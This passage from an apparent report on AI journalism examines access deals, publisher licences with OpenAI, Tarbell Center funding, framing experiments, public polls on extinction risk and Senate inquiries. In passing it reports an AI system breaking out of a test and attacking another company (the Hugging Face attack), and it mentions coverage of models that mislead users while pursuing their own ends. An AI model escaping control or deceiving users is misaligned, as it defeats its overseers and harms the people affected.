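OpenAI helped word the letter that lab staff signed in July 2026. The company has also made financial agreements with several of the news organisations that covered the letter, including the Associated Press and Axios. The fifth question on the substance checklist, about the interests of the people in a story, also applies to newsrooms.

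A documented payment gives an editor a reason to go easy on the payer, but it doesn't prove that the editor did so. Critics of AI journalism often treat the payment as proof of favorable coverage, and defenders make a similar mistake when they offer one tough article as proof that money makes no difference.

### What reporters give for access

In access journalism, reporters depend on the continued cooperation of the people they cover. AI companies can offer them interviews with the chief executive, early access to a new model and briefings before an announcement. Briefings often come with an embargo, as the Wall Street Journal's interview with Jacob Coxon seems to have done. The reporter gets time to read a technical paper before writing about it, and the company gets several stories published at a time it chooses. A reporter whose last article annoyed the company may learn about the next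 model only when the public does. That possibility can affect what reporters write even if nobody threatens them.

Steven Levy has covered technology since 1982 and has written long profiles of OpenAI and Anthropic. He told CJR in 2025 that Anthropic had let him sit in on meetings and interview Dario Amodei several times. When a company gives him access, he said, "I'm going to give them a fair hearing". He also talks to critics, but he would rather supply details that people on any side can use than let the article become a long editorial against the industry.

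Accepting access can work well for a reporter. Microsoft invited Levy in for a story that was mostly about its success, and he used the visit to ask for interviews about a matter European regulators were investigating, the company's treatment of its competitor Slack. Access can also end abruptly. Facebook cooperated with Levy's book about the company, then told him that he had done a fair job and that no one would ever get such access again. If even a fair reporter can't count on the next interview, reporters may gain little by holding back.

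Some executives no longer need reporters. Levy said Mark Zuckerberg now prefers podcasters who won't press him, one of whom asked where he had gone to college. Levy thinks AI companies are still willing to talk to reporters because they are involved in "something pretty scary" and want their side told.

Reporters invited into a company can learn a lot about how insiders reason about racing or alignment, but they are unlikely to find out what the company is hiding. OpenAI's exit contracts became public through leaked documents, and Sutskever was under oath, answering a lawyer's questions, when he explained the memo he had sent to the directors.

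Reporters also come to depend on leakers. Someone who leaks against a company usually belongs to another camp, and the reporter will want that person to call again. The mistaken theories about Altman's firing came largely from unnamed sources. Dependence on a source could be why the Journal's exclusive with Coxon quoted no doubters, but the Associated Press, which had no exclusive, left them out too.

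### Too close or too far away

In *Whoops, The Tech Press Mythologized Another Unethical Asshole*, Bode calls the worst result of access "CEO said a thing!" journalism, in which reporters repeat a chief executive's claims without context, correction or any expert view on whether they are true. Bode thinks this is how Altman came to be treated as a sage, and why so many technology journalists dismissed the directors who fired him in 2023 as cranks.

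Some of the evidence supports him. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles citing only people invested in a product mostly stressed its benefits. Early coverage of Altman's firing also gave plenty of space to his admirers in Silicon Valley while the directors were silent.

Bode's case against Altman rests on a New Yorker investigation that drew on comments from 100 of Altman's associates. Reporters could not have produced it without getting close to those people. Bode writes that Altman got rid of the entire board, but Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. He goes further than the evidence when he says the main purpose of the technology press is to prop up the stories rich people tell about themselves.

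Jasmine Sun makes the opposite complaint, that reporters are too far away. She told The Objective that too few of them live in San Francisco: "You wouldn't cover the White House from San Francisco." She has met journalists on the technology beat who have never used ChatGPT, and she learns more about AI from Twitter and Substack than from any mainstream outlet.

Her comparison with the White House can also be used against her argument. The reporters in Bennett's study had excellent access to Washington, but they still indexed their coverage to the range of official opinion. Reporters who moved to San Francisco could just as easily end up limiting their coverage to the range of opinion inside the labs.

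Reporters' access to AI companies varies widely. A reporter who knew only the press offices in 2024 would have missed the argument over computing power for OpenAI's Superalignment team, while one with friends on the team might have heard about it for months. Cade Metz, who lives in San Francisco, thinks reporters should also travel to places such as Toronto and China, where people build AI and see it quite differently. Getting to know staff and travelling both seem like good ideas, but they cost money that many newsrooms don't have.

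### Licences, lawsuits and shareholdings

Under a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles. The company may want to train its models on them, show or summarise them in answers to users, or both. In May 2025, when the French newspaper Le Monde announced a deal with the AI search company Perplexity, CJR noted that it does not allow training, while Le Monde's earlier agreement with OpenAI does.

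A publisher that objects to an AI company using its articles can sue for breach of copyright, and some publishers sue one company while licensing their work to another. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft and has licensed its work to Amazon. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in May 2024, and its subsidiary Dow Jones sued Perplexity five months later.

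| Publisher | Tie | Date | Sum reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Licence to OpenAI | July 2023 | None |
| New York Times | Lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft | December 2023 | Claims billions of dollars in damages |
| Le Monde | Licence to OpenAI | March 2024 | None |
| News Corp | Licence to OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| The Atlantic | Licence to OpenAI | May 2024 | None |
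| Vox Media | Licence to OpenAI | May 2024 | None |
| Time | Licence to OpenAI | June 2024 | None |
| Axios | OpenAI money for newsrooms in four American cities | January 2025 | None |
| Washington Post | Licence to OpenAI | April 2025 | None |
| New York Times | Licence to Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |

Both payment figures in the table come from reports in the Journal, and News Corp's includes credits for using OpenAI's technology. The other publishers have kept their terms private. Readers therefore can't tell whether a licence provides 1 per cent of a publisher's income or 10, so they can't judge how hard it would be for the publisher to lose it.

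Ownership can tie a publication to a different AI company from the one that pays it, so its financial ties may not all favour the same company. Jeff Bezos owns the Washington Post, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, and he founded Amazon, which had invested $8 billion in OpenAI's rival Anthropic by the end of 2024. Marc Benioff bought Time in 2018, and his company Salesforce has also invested in Anthropic.

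AI companies can also buy an outlet. In April 2026 OpenAI acquired TBPN, a daily online talk show about the technology business, and promised its hosts editorial independence. Ownership is a closer tie than any licence, because the owner can change the staff and the outlet can't end the arrangement by letting a contract lapse. It also suits a company with executives who, like Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, would rather talk to a friendly host than a reporter.

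Individual journalists have conflicts of this kind too. Levy sits on the council of the Authors Guild, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft. He told CJR that he abstained when the council voted, because he writes about those companies, though he thinks they should pay for the books they use.

### Critical stories from paid publishers

Vox published Kelsey Piper's first report on OpenAI's exit contracts on 17 May 2024 and her second on 22 May. On 29 May its publisher, Vox Media, announced a licensing deal with OpenAI. Such negotiations normally take weeks, so Vox Media was probably negotiating with OpenAI while Vox was publishing these damaging reports about the company. The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI the same day, and its technology editor, Damon Beres, immediately wrote an article calling the arrangement a devil's bargain.

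The Journal's exclusive in September 2026 is a slightly weaker test. News Corp was in the third year of its agreement with OpenAI when the paper reported Coxon's accusation that the company was gambling with people's lives. But Coxon had just left Anthropic, and much of the coverage concerned that company. OpenAI's chief scientist had already said publicly that the industry should slow down, so the story was less awkward for OpenAI than it would have been a year earlier.

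These cases show that a publisher with a contract will sometimes print stories that hurt its partner, but the contract could still have a milder effect on less important stories or on which articles editors assign.

Differences in tone between newspapers are not good evidence of an effect either. Vicsek and colleagues found that the Journal was the most positive of the three newspapers they studied and that the Times was more critical. The Journal's publisher now has a contract with OpenAI, and the Times is suing the company. But the articles in the study appeared before any of the agreements or lawsuits in the table, so OpenAI's money did not cause the Journal's friendlier tone.

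Measuring a deal's effect on coverage would require coding an outlet's articles from before and after the deal, along with articles from the same periods at similar outlets that signed nothing. Suppose a newspaper signs with the invented company Larkfield, and the share of its Larkfield stories that report a fault in the models falls from 40 per cent to 30. If the share at comparable papers without a deal fell from 42 per cent to 33 over the same period, nine points of the ten-point fall would probably have happened without the deal. The people coding the articles should not know which paper had the contract. They should also count how many stories each paper ran, since a newspaper can favour a company by writing about it less.

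### Who pays for the Tarbell Center

The fiercest argument about money in AI journalism concerns the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a charity that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022 to pay for reporting on AI in other organisations' newsrooms. According to the Center's *Fellowship* page, fellows train for three months and then spend nine months as reporters at a host newsroom. They earn between $75,000 and $120,000, or up to $135,000 for the most experienced. Past hosts include CBS News, Time and MIT Technology Review, and the Center's partners now also include Fortune, NPR and CNBC.

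The Tarbell Center also makes grants. The smaller ones pay for individual pieces of reporting. In October 2026 the Center announced a much bigger fund for whole teams and programmes, of at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that the first $250,000 went to NPR's Power and Influence team. Another $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, a video show made with NPR by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, former hosts of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork.

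A database of AI safety grants, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, records about $26 million in income for the Center since 2022, nearly all of it from two donors. Coefficient Giving, the foundation that manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave 89 per cent, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave 8 per cent. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The total is slightly too high because it includes $28,650 that the Center returned in September 2026 after falling out with Manifund, the funding platform that runs the database.

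The Tarbell Center and its backers have been fairly open about their aims. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, classed its $575,000 grant for the fellowship as part of its work to build a community of people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks. In an appeal for donations, the Center said newsrooms would fail to cover AI with enough urgency partly because journalists are sceptical about such risks. Journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals", according to *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a recruitment notice on a forum for effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a grave danger.

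The Center has a position on a matter that people inside the labs dispute. Nathan Lambert, for example, would reject the claim that he doubts extinction because he hasn't studied the evidence. But this doesn't show that the Center passes its position on to its reporters.

The same appeal also contains a good criticism of ordinary technology news. According to the appeal, reduced staffs make editors concentrate on the day's events, so even desks that take AI seriously favour model releases and funding deals over slower developments. Product news dominated in Brennen and Nielsen's research in Britain, which supports the point about products. Paying a reporter for nine months is a sensible remedy.

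### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

In the autumn of 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had quietly sent legal threats to non-profit groups that had criticised it. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, a report for Semafor, wrote that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC that the story's author was a Tarbell fellow and that one of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, helped to fund the Tarbell Center. OpenAI did not object to the reporting itself. NBC then added a disclosure to the article.

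OpenAI was right that NBC should have disclosed the Institute's funding in the first version of the story, because the Institute was both a subject of the story and a source of the money behind it. The amount was modest, with Manifund's database recording $150,000 from the Institute, less than 1 per cent of the Center's income, but NBC's readers could not have known that either.

The complaint did not show that the story was wrong. Crosson's main reply, which he gave to Tani, was that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting without addressing its findings. He also said that the Center never directs assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media agreed that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors, though none would speak on the record. OpenAI declined to comment.

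Tani acknowledged that he was in an awkward position, because Semafor had briefly employed a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. He thought fellows had produced legitimate scoops, some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic and some positive about AI. But he also thought editors should hesitate to take reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view on such a large story, at a time when few people trust the media.

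### Checking the critics' figures

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the articles of the Center's 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among their most common subjects, which is unsurprising for reporters hired to cover AI. The Examiner, a conservative publication, did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, so its review can't show that the fellowship changed their coverage.

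The Examiner's examples also fit its argument poorly. The fellows wrote about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy that data centres use. These are the present harms that critics of the extinction debate say the press neglects. Only one topic on the list, models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is close to the argument about alignment.

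The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* is much more hostile. It claims that the Center pays an average of more than $7,600 per article and up to $20,000 for some. The upper limit is correct for 2026, when the Center offered grants of $1,000 to $20,000, according to the call for applications in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026). The average is plausible within that range, but the call gives no average to compare it with. Describing the money as pay for an article is also misleading, because a grant can cover any reporting cost and an investigation can take months.

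Abu-Fadel (2026) made the opposite error in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, writing that the Center had committed only about $400,000 in its first four years. That can't be its total spending, because the Center had 16 fellows in 2025 and offered stipends of up to $70,000. Even at half that rate, the stipends would have come to $560,000 that year. The Center's appeal lists $400,000 as the annual budget for reporting grants alone.

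The Dossier's best argument is that a funder has no need to edit anyone's copy if it can choose who gets paid to write, whatever the sums involved. Outside judges score the applications for reporting grants, but when they disagree, the Center's staff decide. Creative Writing News listed Newton among the judges, along with the editor of the Center's publication, Transformer. Newton's show later received the $480,000, though from a different fund, and nothing suggests he had a say in that decision.

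Host newsrooms interview fellows before accepting them, and their editors can reject any story, which makes it hard for the Center to slant a particular article. But the Center probably does increase the number of articles about AI's dangers, even if each one is fair, because it pays for more people to look for such stories. It says it wants to support 10,000 stories by 2030 and wants newsrooms to treat AI at least as urgently as climate change.

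Grant money may pay for some of what coverage of the labs lacks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, wrote on Manifund that several Tarbell fellows had interviewed him. In his experience, they had read the paper they were asking about, asked critical questions about its limits and made fewer errors than most journalists. He then recommended a $10,000 donation to the Center. He therefore helped to pay reporters who quote him, but he also knows better than most people whether their articles got the research right.

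### Others who fund AI reporting

Opponents of the extinction debate also give grants. The Ford Foundation gave the Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that supports journalism, $525,000 between 2024 and 2026 to train 1,000 journalists. The Ford Foundation's *Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting* gives the grant's purpose as turning policy discussion towards "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios", which expresses a wish to change the subject as clearly as anything the Tarbell Center has written.

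The Pulitzer Center also runs a fellowship that gives each reporter up to $25,000. Its 2026 announcement of nine new fellows, *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, complained that large technology companies were "capturing media through grantmaking" and pushing "extinction narratives". The nine fellows can receive up to $225,000 in total, less than half of what the Tarbell Center gave to one show.

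No one has shown that donors on either side dictate what reporters write, but their funding does affect which parts of the subject get covered. A reporter on the Pulitzer Center's programme is likely to look into surveillance or governments' use of algorithms, while a reporter on Tarbell's is more likely to read a paper about alignment. Lab insiders argue mostly about questions of the second kind, though the question of who should be able to stop a project falls under both.

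The companies fund journalism too. Abu-Fadel noted that OpenAI has supported the American Journalism Project, which helps local news organisations, and fellowships at the Lenfest Institute. The Objective reported that Microsoft is a partner in the Online News Association's programme on AI in journalism. These schemes mostly concern how newsrooms use AI, not how they cover it. An editor whose newsroom depends on OpenAI's support for a new tool could still be reluctant to offend the company, and critics who scrutinise the Tarbell Center should examine that possibility equally.

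### What outlets tell their readers

The Institute for Nonprofit News, an association of American newsrooms, checks its members' independence and finances. Its communications director, Sharene Azmi, told CJR that fears about donors are overblown, because people used to say the same about advertisers. That comparison is not entirely reassuring, since newspapers separated their advertising and editorial departments because advertisers did try to influence coverage. *Ethically Navigating Editorial Relationships with Newsroom Donors*, from New York University's ethics and journalism programme, is more cautious. It advises outlets to tell readers that donors fund them, and warns that conflicts can be especially difficult when there is a single large donor. Coefficient Giving is such a donor for the Tarbell Center.

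Disclosure varies in practice. The Tarbell Center names donors who give more than $10,000, but the Examiner found the Future of Life Institute's gift listed only as between $100,000 and $1 million. Tarbell asks host newsrooms to disclose its support, yet NBC did so only after a complaint. Vox and the Wall Street Journal have used a standard sentence saying their publishers have agreements with OpenAI, and the Times mentions its lawsuit in many articles about the company. These sentences disclose the tie but not its value, and they often appear at the bottom of the page, where readers who stop halfway will miss them.

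Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) sets out the most detailed rules. Staff may not own shares in the companies they cover. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't write about that company and must disclose the marriage when writing about its rivals. The publication names its funders in any story about them, and it will not attribute a press officer's words to "a source familiar".

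It also tells readers that it believes transformative AI may be close and might endanger society, and that both possibilities deserve to be taken seriously. This is more useful than a funding notice, which names a foundation but leaves readers to guess what it wants. Readers who know an editor's opinion can look for what the article leaves out.

Transformer's rules exempt friendships, and few other outlets ask about them. Reporters and lab staff in San Francisco go to the same parties, and a reporter may learn what a lab's staff are arguing about from a friend who works there. Ed Zitron, in The Objective, borrowed his advice from the film *Almost Famous*, in which an older critic warns a young one not to make friends with the rock stars. Sun's advice to move closer makes those friendships more likely, and readers have no way of knowing about them.

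## What framing does to readers: experiments and polls

Reporters' friendships and funding matter to the public only if the resulting stories change what readers know or believe. To test whether they do, researchers give people different versions of a story and compare their answers afterwards. They have done this many times with election news and a few times with news about AI, but apparently never with news of a dispute inside an AI company.

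### Strategy news in politics

In Cappella and Jamieson's Philadelphia experiment, people who got strategy-framed coverage of the mayoral race were more cynical about politics afterwards, meaning more likely to believe that politicians care only about winning. Newspaper and television coverage both had this effect, and the effects added up when people got both.

In *The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy*, political communication scholar Alon Zoizner later pooled 54 findings on strategy coverage from 32 studies with 38,658 respondents. Some of the studies were unpublished, which helps offset journals' preference for striking results. Strategy coverage raised cynicism by 0.32 standard deviations and lowered knowledge of the issues by 0.31, both fairly small effects. A randomly chosen person who had seen strategy coverage would be more cynical than a randomly chosen person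 who had not about 59 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. They would know less about the issues about as often.

People also rated the strategy stories less favourably (by 0.22), which is some evidence against the view that audiences want a contest. But Zoizner found no evidence that such coverage makes people participate less in politics.

Strategy coverage may even do some good. In *Strategy News Is Good News*, Zoizner and his co-authors found, through a survey experiment and a separate analysis of survey data, that it lowered people's hostility towards the other party. One possible reason is that stories about tactics give partisans less policy to fight over.

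### From elections to companies

The finding about knowledge probably also applies to coverage of AI companies. Readers of the Larkfield strategy story never hear about the test results. Voters can learn a candidate's policies from debates, advertisements and leaflets, but someone who reads about a resignation at an AI company may never come across the argument anywhere else, so the loss of knowledge could be greater than in politics. It could also be smaller, if most readers would give up on an issue story about alignment after two paragraphs.

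The election findings on cynicism are harder to apply to AI coverage. Voters bring party loyalties to an election story and can punish a politician they distrust, while few readers have any loyalty to Anthropic or a vote on who runs it. A strategy story also has less room to lower trust in the leaders of AI companies, since 74 per cent of Americans already had little or no trust in them, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some of that distrust may be deserved. A reader who became more suspicious of Sam Altman after his former directors testified would count as more cynical in an experiment, though the testimony was a fair reason for suspicion.

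Reporters should worry more that suspicion may spread to the person giving the warning. The strategy version of the Larkfield story encourages readers to attribute Joan Tarrant's resignation to the budget fight she lost. They may then discount her test results without seeing them.

Researchers could test this cheaply by randomly assigning people to read one of the two Larkfield stories, then asking them what Tarrant thought was wrong with the software and how far they trusted her and the chief executive. They would need about 165 people for each story to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect on knowledge as large as Zoizner's average.

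### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Six days after Jacob Coxon resigned, when Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk were all urging a slowdown, Natasha Lennard of The Intercept argued in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that it hardly mattered what the three men believed. She called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

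Ball (2026) made the same case in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published on the same day, and El Louadi (2025) made a scholarly version of it the previous November in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. When the journal Nature told people in 2023 to stop talking about AI doomsday, *Big bang, low bar* replied that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't settle whether the discussion does any harm.

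Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether stories about AI's existential risks draw attention away from its immediate harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

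Each participant in the main groups saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about catastrophic risks, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers started from real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

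Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

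| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of present harms | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only the first figure, an increase, stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, three or four would look true by chance at the usual threshold.

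The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment supports Lennard, and it only just missed significance after the correction. But it did not recur in the larger third experiment, where people thought AI more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and present harms more likely, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction.

That is good evidence about how readers respond over a few minutes, but Lennard's argument is mostly about institutions. A reader can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a front page has room for only a few stories, and a parliamentary committee that spends its morning on extinction can't spend it on data centres. Hoes herself said in the University of Zurich's announcement that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems",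 and the word "automatically" allows for cases in which it does.

Another limitation is that the control group read nothing. An editor who runs a story about extinction may be dropping one about biased hiring software, and readers then lose whatever concern the dropped story would have raised. A comparison with people who read nothing can't measure that loss. It would be better to compare the extinction group with the group that read about present harms, which anyone could do because Hoes and Gilardi have published their data.

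Testing whether newspaper coverage of existential risks displaces coverage of other topics requires counting stories. In the articles that Allaham and colleagues collected up to October 2024, existential risks came up too rarely to have displaced much else. Nobody has published a similar count for September 2026, when existential risks surely made up a larger share of coverage.

Lennard's own examples somewhat weaken her argument. Opposition to data centres and to AI in schools grew in the three years after the heads of the leading labs signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, so the warnings can't have distracted people much. Three weeks after Coxon's resignation, Quinnipiac found that Americans were still more worried about people using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33 per cent).

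Some campaigners think that warnings about extinction move people too little. To learn how to win public support for regulation, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They found that extinction was the weakest theme and that jobs and children were the strongest, and concluded that warnings about extinction had not produced lasting support. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters at the start of June 2026. In that poll, 27 per cent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. A fear that ranks so low is unlikely to be crowding out voters' other concerns, but it could still take up the time of officials, who hear about it directly from chief executives.

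### Whose warnings people believe

Most of the warnings that made news came from people with a stake in the companies. No published experiment seems to have randomly varied the source of an AI warning to test whether readers believe an employee who resigns more than a chief executive or a professor who says the same thing.

*The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, an experiment on how people respond when scientists disagree, treats trust as depending on a person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Someone like Coxon scores well on ability because he has trained AI models, and giving up shares suggests integrity. Ball disagrees about ability and thinks working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

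Chief executives are even harder to place. People usually give more weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interests, and a company leader who warns that the product could kill everyone seems to be making one. But Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued, much as Karl Bode had, that such warnings also advertise the technology. A reader who agrees will see the warning as self-promotion.

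Two studies from 2026 come closest to testing this, though neither had a control group. The first is *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) by Engagious, a company that tests political messages. It describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who listened to a script and turned a dial to show their reactions. Engagious ran one round in late July and another in August.

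In July the script told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Before the second round, the full story of the attack on Hugging Face came out, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect", and people who had considered talk of catastrophe conjecture now found it plausible.

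An incident seems to have persuaded people when famous names did not, but Engagious also made other changes to the script between the rounds. The new version acknowledged that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising. The company published no scores or participant numbers. It wanted a message that would build support for regulation, so it had no reason to look for a fairer one. Still, the result should interest reporters because it suggests that evidence, the second item on the substance checklist, persuades sceptical readers more than the speaker's title does.

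Whether or not they feared a catastrophe, participants in the July round also supported all six proposed policies, such as requiring companies to report worrying incidents. A story that leaves readers unconvinced about extinction may therefore make little difference to what they want governments to do.

The second study measured how an audience responded to outside critics of the labs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a talk, debate and question session at Harvard University in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Researchers gave the audience the same survey before and after the event, and matched both sets of answers for 89 people.

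The typical estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The share who thought reducing the danger should be a global priority was already 93 per cent and rose to 96. The event had the most effect on people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent of whom raised their estimates and none of whom lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20 per cent lowered them.

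People who choose to spend an evening on such a book are not typical, as their starting estimate of 50 per cent shows. The pattern among newcomers may still apply more widely, because most people who read about a resignation from an AI company are newcomers too, although they don't get an evening's discussion with replies from the other side. The experts moved in the opposite direction, which suggests that background knowledge makes a warning less persuasive, perhaps because they had heard the arguments before or knew better objections.

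### Polls before and after September 2026

Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI repeatedly in 2026 but seldom asked the same question twice. The table compares four polls on extinction. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives the figures for the first, and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives those for the third.

| Poll | Date | Answer |
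|---|---|---|
| Yahoo and YouGov | October 2025 | 53% thought AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 27% thought AI likely to make humanity extinct |
| Politico | Mid-September 2026 | About two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival |

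These polls are a poor measure of how much fear grew over the summer. The last figure is nearly triple the second, but the first two polls, both from before Coxon's resignation, differ by 26 points, more than the 20 points between the first and the last. One of those two sampled all adults and the other only registered voters, and their questions offered different answers. "Concerned" is also an easier word to agree to than "likely". A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on an effective altruism forum, pointed out that a question about concern is ambiguous, because people may answer it by judging how probable extinction is or how bad it would be.

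The Politico poll also shows how much a headline can add. Anadolu Agency wrote that a majority "see risk". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, described them as afraid, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described them as terrified. Someone who told a pollster that there was a moderate risk may have been calm about it.

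Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare. The few repeated questions show much smaller changes than the table does. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), which ended on 20 September, 39 per cent of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. The poll's margin of error was 3 points, so the margin for the difference between two such polls is about 4, and the rise may be due to chance. In a Quinnipiac poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from March.

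Neither question mentions extinction, so worry about extinction could have risen a lot without affecting the answers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about extinction rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Three years passed between the two surveys, so Coxon's resignation can't explain all of the change among liberals, and conservatives lived through the same events without becoming more worried. Conservatives may follow different news outlets, or may have listened to an administration whose AI adviser called the alarm a panic.

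People had clearer opinions on what to do. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac found that 30 per cent favoured stopping work on powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, a proposal close to Coxon's. So the lab employees who asked in July for the means to slow down were asking for something most of the public would accept.

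### What a change after the news can't show

Even if worry about extinction rose in September, a poll can't separate the effect of the news stories from the effect of the events they reported, because both came at once. An AI system had broken out of a test and attacked another company, and a plain report of that fact alone would have given readers a reason to worry more. Framing could explain only the part of the rise that the events themselves don't explain.

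Other news, including the arguments over data centres, was also affecting people. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent had followed the news that major AI companies wanted slower development. Those who followed it most closely may already have been the most worried. If so, comparing them with everyone else would overstate how much the coverage alarmed people.

Interviewing the same people again removes one of these problems. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 1,241 of the 1,320 adults who answered questions about AI in June and July had also taken part in the previous round, in February and March. Another round after September would show which people had changed their minds and by how much, but not why.

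To isolate the effect of framing, researchers would need to give groups of readers the same facts in differently written stories. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment close to this design. Participants answered the same questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. Some packets described AI systems in human terms, while others avoided such language. A separate "Doomsday" packet stressed severe risks to society, to check that a single reading session could shift opinions at all. A version for lab disputes could use Coxon's resignation, with one group reading Gizmodo's jokes about a Doomlord and another reading a report of the same length that included Evan Hubinger's reply and Nathan Lambert's objections.

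## What reaches lawmakers

Members of Congress read the same news as other people, but they leave a better record of how they used it. A senator who wants a briefing writes to colleagues to explain why, sponsors publish press releases with their bills, and witnesses submit written testimony. Readers can check these documents to see whether the writer relied on a news story, a post, a technical investigation or a person, and how much of the insiders' argument remains. Enough of these documents exist to do this for both the OpenAI departures of May 2024 and the alarm of September 2026.

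### From a shortage of chips to a whistleblower bill

Jan Leike's complaint that his team lacked computing power reached the Senate within ten weeks. On 22 July 2024, after press reports about OpenAI's safety work and employment practices, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii sent Sam Altman a list of questions. They asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise to spend 20 per cent of its computing resources on safety research, and whether it would stop enforcing its exit agreements.

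Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not one team. That is hard to reconcile with the July 2023 announcement, in which OpenAI committed the computing power to aligning superintelligence. The senators had the right number, but Kwon's interpretation applied it to a broader range of work, which could include stopping a chatbot from insulting its users.

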